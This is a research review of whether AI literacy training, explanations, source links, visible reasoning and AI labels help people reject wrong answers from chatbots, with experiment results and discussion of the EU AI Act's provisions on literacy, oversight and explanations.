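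Two earlier experiments had better results. As Puppart and Aru report, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that a short text reduced overreliance by cautioning people that an AI model performs worse on data unlike any it has seen before. Morrill and Noetel (2023) found that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT. The contents of the texts may also matter. Chiang and Yin's participants learned of a condition that makes the model less reliable, which could help them decide when to doubt it. The Estonian text correctly warned that ChatGPT's mistakes are unpredictable, but that doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt. The Estonian experiment also had only 36 pupils, so the results may not really conflict.

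Telling people that AI is unreliable can lower their trust in it without reducing the influence of what it writes. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) gave people a text about AI's unreliability before they read a misleading article written by AI. According to the Royal Society's press release, the text lowered general trust in AI-generated information, but the article still influenced people's reasoning just as much. Correcting the article's content afterwards worked better. Once people have read a plausible argument, they may use it in their reasoning whatever they think of its source.

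*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* reports a somewhat better result with a misleading AI article about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before seeing the article, some participants read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, and others read the explanation and did an educational activity. Both versions reduced trust in AI and weakened the article's effect on beliefs. Adding the activity made both reductions larger, but the article still influenced people's beliefs. Neither study tested whether people also became more sceptical of accurate AI articles, so the results don't show whether the training preserves warranted trust.

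A health-literacy trial did test for unwanted caution. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports results from 592 Australian adults without a university education who had recently used ChatGPT. Some watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a version made of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated their intention to ask ChatGPT about various situations on a five-point scale. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's interpretation, the average was 2.42 after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the control group. For less risky questions, the groups showed no detectable difference.

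This is the selectivity that the Estonian text lacked, and the sample was large. But the participants only said what they would do, and people who are worried about a symptom at night may act differently. The trial also measured which questions people would ask but not how they would judge the answers, and someone who asks ChatGPT only the safer questions may still believe everything it replies.

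### Practice with a chatbot

Practical training shows people what to do about a doubtful answer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, then discussed common problems in chatbot answers. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (the instruction typed into a chatbot) would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, and judged the result. Where necessary, they revised the prompt or asked a further question. The researchers later tested the pupils on science problems that had not appeared in the exercises.

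Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Every problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, while the other half left some of it out and tended to produce generic or incomplete answers. Pupils did not know that some prompts were incomplete. They received the problems on paper so that they could not paste them into the chatbot.

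| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted underspecified prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted well-specified prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an underspecified prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Most impressively, pupils from the workshop who had accepted a poor prompt were twice as likely to ask the chatbot follow-up questions, and in their group these questions were associated with better final answers.

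Accepting a poor prompt, however, is a different mistake from accepting a wrong answer, because pupils decide whether to accept the prompt before the chatbot answers. The study's closest measure of overreliance is the pupils' judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups judged the answers more accurately when the prompt had been good, and the difference between good and poor prompts was larger in the workshop group (p = .012). Clerc and colleagues take this larger difference as a sign of more accurate judgement. But they analysed only the cases in which pupils had accepted the suggested prompt, and the workshop had changed which prompts pupils accepted, so the two groups were judging somewhat different sets of answers.

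It is also unclear whether the workshop made pupils better at recognising poor prompts or just more likely to reject any prompt. Their acceptance of poor prompts fell more than their acceptance of good ones, but not significantly more. Sensitivity (d′), calculated here for prompts rather than answers, was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without, but this difference was not significant either.

However, rejecting good prompts did less harm after the workshop. Pupils without training scored an average of 4.3 points lower out of 20 when they replaced a good prompt than when they used it, whereas workshop pupils scored 1.6 points higher. The workshop pupils may have learned to write adequate replacements. If so, practice can reduce the harm from excessive caution, which the Estonian text could not do for pupils who rejected a correct solution.

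The comparison between the groups is weaker than in a randomised trial because the timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so one group may have been better at science from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were on average weaker or less interested, their absence makes the workshop look more effective than it was. Clerc and colleagues account for each pupil answering several problems but not for similarities between pupils in the same class, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they report. This matters most for results near the usual threshold of .05, such as the final scores (p = .040) and the acceptance of poor prompts (p = .022). The difference in follow-up questions is large enough to be more convincing, at least two days after the workshop.

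In another practical exercise, people play the part of a language model. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial in which users choose the next word, imitate model answers and pick the better of two replies, while a score tracks their training. They randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. A chatbot then asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels, marking some as featured.

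People who had done the tutorial had 42% lower odds of giving money or choosing a featured hotel, but the effect is uncertain (95% interval 1% to 66%). Resisting persuasion is also different from rejecting a wrong answer. People who had done the tutorial were somewhat less likely to agree to each request, including a donation to Save the Children, which is not a mistake. Among people who paid, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot that had no cause. This could indicate better judgement, but the comparisons exclude everyone who gave nothing.

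The tutorial also included examples of manipulative messages and showed how language models use emotional appeals, so its effect may come from this warning rather than from understanding how models learn. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, so lower trust alone cannot easily explain why the two groups behaved differently.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

Longer training does not fully protect people from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They could consult advice from ChatGPT and ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the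 researchers had planted errors in the ChatGPT advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or contradicted them, and sensible next steps. Doctors whose advice contained no planted errors averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in the accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis was 18.3 points. Both averages include the cases without planted errors, so the loss on the three affected cases was probably about twice as large.

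Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but not whether training reduces that vulnerability. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT. Doctors in the error-free group had good advice on all six cases, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of help from right advice. A doctor who recognised every planted error but had to work out those diagnoses alone could still have scored below a colleague who was given the right advice. The trial supports its conclusion that flawed advice degrades performance relative to good advice, but it did not measure how the doctors would have done without AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi,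 Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether additional cues protect doctors who have had AI literacy training.

A larger exercise with medical students did record their judgments before they saw the AI's advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the rest, with the weakest students gaining most. Students who improved and students who got worse both reported more influence from the AI than those whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could evidently notice its influence but not reliably tell whether it was helping.

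The exercise had no comparison group that missed the lecture, so it cannot show what the lecture contributed. Most of the changes were for the better, so simply teaching these students to distrust the chatbot might have made their diagnoses worse.

Experience in the subject protects people from deferring to wrong AI advice more than anyone has yet shown that AI courses do, but not completely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the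 radiologists had some reason to trust the later ones. But experience with mammograms let some of them recognize wrong suggestions, which knowing how AI systems learn would not have done on its own.

### Who relies on AI in everyday life

People who already know a lot about AI seem less inclined to follow it blindly, even without training from researchers. Puppart and Aru report that, in Horowitz and Kahn (2023), people with more background knowledge of AI tended to both overrely and underrely on it less. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment in line with an AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. That comparison measures agreement with the AI rather than mistakes, and the clinicians who knew machine learning may have differed from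 the others in many other ways.

Knowledge of the subject may explain some of these links. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students with greater programming literacy relied on AI more appropriately in a programming task (r = .370), probably because they could judge its recommendations. Enjoyment of thinking was just as strongly linked to appropriate reliance (r = .371). None of the traits measured before the task predicted overreliance, so these measures would not have identified the students who most needed training.

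Self-rated literacy is an even less certain guide. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI and familiarity with it had almost no correlation with their final scores (r = .01) and did not predict how they handled prompts. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), people used ChatGPT to solve reasoning problems from a law-school admission test. Participants overestimated how well they had done, and those with higher AI literacy scores judged their own performance less accurately. A course that raises people's confidence in their AI skills may therefore leave them less likely to notice when they need to check the AI's answers.

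Tully, Longoni and Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, apparently because it seemed magical to them. Explaining how AI works could remove some of that appeal. But people who are willing to use a system don't necessarily accept its mistakes, and someone who stops using a good system because it no longer seems magical has not improved their judgement.

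Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues (2025) found more selective caution in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, a study of 1,921 people in 20 countries. People with better statistical literacy trusted algorithms less for high-stakes decisions, but more for low-stakes decisions when the algorithm was familiar. This resembles the Australian health trial, in which people became warier only of the riskier questions. However, the participants responded to hypothetical scenarios, and high stakes are a reason to check an answer rather than evidence that it is wrong.

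### The European Union's AI Act

European Union law addresses both AI literacy and automation bias. Article 4 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure, as far as they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the systems for them. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their work, such as a law firm whose lawyers use a chatbot. Measures to improve literacy should take account of people's knowledge and training and how they will use the system. The article began to apply on 2 February 2025. Employers may want to check its current wording, because in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies with a duty on the Commission and national governments to encourage such training.

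The article as adopted does not require anyone to test whether trained staff accept fewer wrong answers, so a firm could give its lawyers a text much like the Estonian one and consider the requirement met.

Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output (automation bias), interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. A general chatbot that a lawyer uses for research would normally fall outside this article.

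The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Providers have until those dates to find out whether knowing about automation bias helps overseers resist it.

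## Do explanations help people reject wrong answers?

Explanations usually make people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether or not it is right. An explanation can help people reject a wrong answer if it makes the mistake easy to spot, but few explanations do. Links to sources have worked somewhat better, although most people don't open them.

### What users see

Systems that sort cases or make predictions often come with feature weights, numbers showing how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A tool that estimates house prices might show that floor area raised its estimate and a busy road lowered it. One way to calculate the weights for a text is to delete one word at a time and measure how much the output changes. The interface can then highlight the words that mattered most.

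Chatbots give reasons in ordinary sentences, usually without being asked, and some add links to sources. Reasoning models also generate a long intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. Users may see this text, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

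### Stated reasons and real ones

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find the explanation coherent) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goals).

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, so its explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed explanations for wrong answers for an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, so they asked ChatGPT why each wrong answer was correct. It produced a paragraph of supporting details for each one, similar to the paragraphs it wrote when simply asked the question.

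Many users take an AI's explanations at face value. Kim and colleagues observed 16 people using ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses gave a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw explanations in isolation rated unfaithful ones as no less trustworthy than genuine ones.

However, an explanation can help a reader catch a single wrong answer even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the system reached that answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the system came up with it, so a reader who can follow the proof can find the faulty step. A perfectly faithful report that a model relied heavily on the word "California" may do little to help a reader judge whether the model's answer is true.

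Faithfulness matters more for judging the system as a whole. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of her age but gives lack of experience as the reason. A recruiter who checks her experience won't discover the age bias, and so won't learn to doubt the tool's decisions about older applicants.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people overrely when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. On their account, people weigh the costs and benefits of checking, often without realising it, so an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task. People should also check more when a right answer is worth more to them. A simple version of this can be written as an inequality:

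> A person checks the answer if (q − p) × V > C

Here p is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, and q is how likely they think they are to get the right answer if they check. V is how much better a right answer is than a wrong one. C is the effort needed for the easiest way to check, which may be using the explanation or doing the whole task from scratch.

For example, a paralegal asks a chatbot whether a later court has overturned a judgment. She thinks the chatbot is 90% likely to be right (p = 0.9), and she would be certain after checking (q = 1), so q − p is 0.1. A mistake would cost her firm $200, which makes checking worth 0.1 × $200 = $20. Her time costs $40 an hour, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than half an hour.

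| What the chatbot gives her | Time needed to check | Cost | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 1 hour | $40 | No |
| An answer and a long legal argument | 1 hour | $40 | No |
| An answer and a link to the later judgment | 6 minutes | $4 | Yes |

The argument doesn't help, because verifying it takes her as long as doing the research herself. If a mistake would cost $1,000, checking would be worth $100 and she would do it in all three cases.

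The inequality also shows that an explanation can make checking easier but leave people less inclined to do it. If a well-written argument convinces the paralegal that the chatbot is 99% likely to be right, checking is worth only $2 to her, and she won't open the link. Vasconcelos and colleagues set this effect aside by designing their experiments to keep trust as constant as possible.

### The maze experiments

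Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with a total of 731 online participants. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a path leading to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people worked on mazes 10, 25 or 50 squares across. Drawing the path as a coloured line reduced overreliance in the largest mazes but had no detectable effect on it in the other two sizes. This fits the account, since smaller mazes are easier to solve without help. In the largest mazes, the line also made people's final answers more accurate, so they were not just rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right.

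The second experiment replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". People overrelied on the AI more with the directions than with the line, and about as much as with no explanation. The directions described the same path, but following them square by square took a lot of work.

The third experiment made mistakes more obvious by either stopping the line when it hit a wall or turning it blue on the other side. No one who saw the blue line accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong suggestions each, so the true rate of overreliance could still be several per cent. The blue line also required someone to have found the error already. A system that could detect where its path crossed a wall could use the same check to discard the path and look for another.

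In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they solved correctly, and they overrelied on the AI less when a correct answer earned 50 cents. Unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, they received no feedback while their pay varied, which suggests that higher pay can reduce overreliance without feedback. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay for the AI's help. They valued the help more when the maze was harder and the explanation simpler.

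The account explains these results well, but mazes are unusually easy to check once someone has drawn the path. A path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right. Reasons for a historical or medical claim rarely work like this, because the reader also has to check whether the reasons are true. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every wrong path contained a visible mistake, whereas a chatbot's argument for a wrong answer may contain none that a layperson can see.

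### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim and colleagues tested explanations that people cannot verify just by looking at them. In their main experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. The responses included a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. They could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves.

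| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answers right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations without sources increased agreement with right answers by 11.0 percentage points but also with wrong answers by 4.6, so they reduced underreliance and increased overreliance. Sources without explanations reduced both errors, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10.0.

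Signal detection theory separates people's readiness to accept an answer (the criterion, c) from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity, d′). Compared with the answer alone, explanations made people readier to accept what Theta told them, lowering the criterion from −0.61 to −0.86, but raised sensitivity only from −0.33 to −0.17. Sources raised sensitivity to 0.15 and barely changed the criterion. Sensitivity was negative with the answer alone because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers seemed more plausible than its right ones. They did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them Theta's, so these figures include people who would have agreed with Theta anyway.

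Sources alone gave the best results only because Theta was wrong so often. If people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69.2% of questions right with sources alone and 74.2% with sources and an explanation. The combination does better than sources alone once the system is right more than about 57% of the time. People might behave differently with a more accurate system, but this calculation shows why removing explanations from an accurate chatbot could do more harm than good.

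### Who opened the sources

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link, and 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were none. Participants chose whether to open the links, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even after opening a source, people agreed with 63% of Theta's wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

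Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when sources were included, seemingly because some people found the correct information in the links. People also spent the most additional time on wrong answers with sources, and 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when a source contradicted it. Several participants said that links made Theta more credible, but if sources only made answers look more respectable, they should have increased agreement with wrong answers too.

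Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they watched their 16 earlier participants use ChatGPT. Participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. Asking ChatGPT follow-up questions, such as how confident it was or why it might be wrong, rarely changed their conclusions.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

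Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one example, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

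A visible contradiction seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect, because people agreed with about 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation. The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference. Still, readers needed only simple arithmetic to notice the mistake about Brazil. Most people who saw a contradiction accepted the answer anyway, much like the Estonian pupils who accepted a weight of −200 grams.

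### Evidence on the same screen

Links might work better if people didn't have to leave the page. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants that put the evidence next to the AI's verdict. Each participant assessed eight claims using an AI system that judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to reveal the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also received an explanation of the verdict or of why the system was more or less certain. All participants then decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

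Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not it gave an explanation. People who received explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The experiment suggests that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand, but their opinion that it was useful doesn't show that it helped them reject wrong verdicts.

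It also suggests that explanations draw people's attention away from evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people likewise opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .086). People who already trust the system may be the most likely to skip the evidence, and they are also the people who most need it when the system is wrong.

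In early trials of Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants deciding whether each claim was true often read the evidence documents and ignored the AI. This is a reasonable way to check a claim, but it takes time, so the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim in the final version.

### Opposing effects in a pricing task

An experiment on pricing found signs that explanations both make AI advice easier to check and increase trust in it. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI system, and showed some of them feature weights to explain each recommendation. They counted how often people switched from a right answer to wrong advice and from a wrong answer to right advice.

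Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the system seem more transparent, which was directly associated with fewer switches to wrong advice. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the decision, and both views were associated with more switches to wrong advice. They found no comparable pattern for right advice.

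This could explain why experiments with explanations so often find little overall change, since two effects can cancel each other out. However, Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations but measured people's attitudes, which may be linked to mistakes for other reasons. For example, someone bad at judging prices may both think highly of the system and follow it more. Their account of how explanations work is plausible, but varying trust or responsibility directly would test it better.

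Other research also suggests that people take explanations as a reason to stop thinking. Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and a simulated radiology task. These did not reduce automation bias and sometimes increased it, but they helped people finish sooner.

### Visible chains of reasoning

A reasoning trace might help users catch mistakes because it shows more of the work, or it might impress them with its length. Palod and colleagues tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished high school, so they could follow some of the science but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers, four of them wrong, were correct, and earned 25 cents for every accurate judgement.

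Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the other two columns.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
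| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw the full trace were just as accurate overall as those who saw these arguments. They accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones, and their sensitivity was about the same (d′ of 0.58, compared with 0.54 for the arguments and 0.19 for the answer alone). With about 200 judgements in each group, even the largest difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

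"False trust", the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. This contradicts the paper's claim that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who saw only the answer knew too little to judge it. That seems reasonable, but it also means that even one-sided reasons may have given people some basis for judging the answer.

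The experiment shows that explanations do little for people who have no other way to check an answer. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and none of the explanations raised accuracy much above 60%. Presenting both sides looks promising but needs a much larger trial. It was the only format that lowered acceptance of wrong answers by more than a point or two while raising acceptance of right ones.

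Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that visible reasoning encourages deference. A chain of thought contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make the system seem like a person thinking. In their view, this makes the system look like something one could defer to, and people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since nobody defers to everyone who can think. Lack and colleagues conclude that designers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, and that AI literacy training should warn against the practice.

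That recommendation goes further than the evidence. Its proponents also write that chains of thought do not necessarily increase deference. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, the full trace raised acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones. Participants also rated traces and summaries as the least helpful formats for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they saw a mind at work. Traces can be unfaithful, which is a good reason not to treat them as a record of how the model works. But hiding all reasons would also hide the contradictions and faulty steps that some users notice.

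### Reviews of the research

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple may even reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. More effort spent on verification reduced complacency, so they recommend explanations that prompt people to check for themselves.

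Their warning about simple explanations is compatible with the maze experiments, where simpler explanations worked better. The coloured line was simple in a way that made mistakes easy to see, whereas a short, confident sentence may hide a mistake completely. The review covers only journal articles, so it leaves out the conference papers where computer scientists publish much of their work on chatbots, including Kim and colleagues' experiment.

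*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no detectable difference. This finding averages over many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations may help and others may harm. Still, it suggests that adding whatever explanation is available does not reliably improve decisions.

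### Explanations built for checking

Supporters of explanations can reply that most experiments tested the wrong kind. Feature weights describe what influenced a model, and chatbot explanations give reasons to accept the answer, but neither was designed to help people find mistakes. Vasconcelos makes this point in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023). She notes that developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task, and says "maybe we need to build some."

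The results for source links partly support this reply. Links are meant to let people check claims, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment they reduced both kinds of error, but explanations did not. If explanations failed simply because people never use additional information, links should have failed too.

But people opened sources in only about a quarter of the cases where they were available, which shows the limits of the reply. In everyday use the figure may be far lower. Lack and colleagues cite research finding that less than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, click a link to check it. The lawyers who cited six invented cases had also, in a sense, received an answer they could have checked.

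Sources can also be wrong or conflict with one another, as they did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. A source helps when it settles the question and the reader can understand it.

The coloured line in the mazes avoided most of these problems because people saw the mistake without opening anything. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent might be to show, next to each claim, the sentence from a source that supports it, and to mark claims that have none. Checking a claim would then take a few seconds of reading. The system would still have to choose the right sentence, and a user who trusts the answer might not read it. Some researchers therefore try to make people engage with explanations, for instance by showing only part of one, which reduced overreliance in two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*.

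### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess creditworthiness. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

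Article 86 gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, who can use it only after the decision is made. A rejected job applicant can ask for an explanation, but the article doesn't give the recruiter one while she is deciding whether to follow the tool. The right could affect how much she defers to the tool only indirectly, if knowing that she may have to explain a rejection makes her examine that rejection more carefully.

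The article could do more for the applicant. HKUST found a reluctance to appeal AI decisions, and an explanation that only sounds reasonable might add to it. Some applicants would be satisfied to read in a letter that the tool gave great weight to experience, even though they couldn't check anything from that. But an applicant with six years in the field would see the mistake at once on reading that the tool counted two years of relevant experience and the job required five.

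To reduce unwarranted deference, explanations under Article 86 would therefore need to include the facts about the person that the decision depended on, in a form the person can check against what they know. They would also have to be faithful, meaning that they give the actual reasons for the decision, because disproving a reason that played no part in it would not show that the decision was wrong. They should also make clear whether anyone at the company examined the tool's recommendation or simply accepted it.

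## Do AI labels and general warnings change behaviour?

AI labels and general warnings can make people think less of AI-written content, but there is little evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The main exception is a series of experiments in which people could see the AI's mistakes just by looking at a picture. Even there, a general warning helped in one experiment but barely helped when the researchers repeated it. Accuracy figures help people choose between AI systems, but don't help them tell which of a system's answers are right.

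### What each message can do

An AI label tells people that an AI wrote something or is replying to them. A general warning adds that the system can be wrong, as in OpenAI's notice to ChatGPT users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." An accuracy statement gives the error rate, such as "20% of its recommendations are wrong".

All three messages are the same for every answer, so they don't show which answers are wrong. They can still help indirectly, by making checking seem more worthwhile. The paralegal who thought her chatbot was 90% likely to be right valued checking at $20, so she skipped an hour of research that would have cost $40. If a warning lowered her estimate to 70%, checking would be worth $60 to her and she would do the research. But if the research took three hours, she still wouldn't do it, and the warning would leave her with a vague doubt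 she couldn't settle.

These messages should therefore work best when checking is easy and people just haven't thought of doing it.

### Labels on true and false posts

Lin and Zhang, in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 had written all eight in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network. Four were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly added a red notice to some posts, warning that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

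Readers who saw the label rated true posts about 0.2 points less credible on a five-point scale and false posts more credible, so they were worse at telling the two apart. The paralegal's banner at least didn't make her worse at spotting errors, and changed only how readily she accepted answers.

Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, but also as cold, which hurts correct explanations. They did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement, so they gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale. Lin and Zhang had chosen true posts that an earlier group rated above 3.5 and false posts that it rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so a drift towards 3 would produce this pattern.

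The label lowered ratings of true posts more among people with more negative attitudes to AI. On one of the two topics, it also raised their ratings of false posts less than it raised other people's. Even so, they did not use the label to identify false posts.

The result needs repeating elsewhere. Lin and Zhang note that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones, and most earlier studies found that labels simply lowered ratings. Participants also saw a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts, so they may have assumed that people wrote the unlabelled ones. They only rated the posts, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

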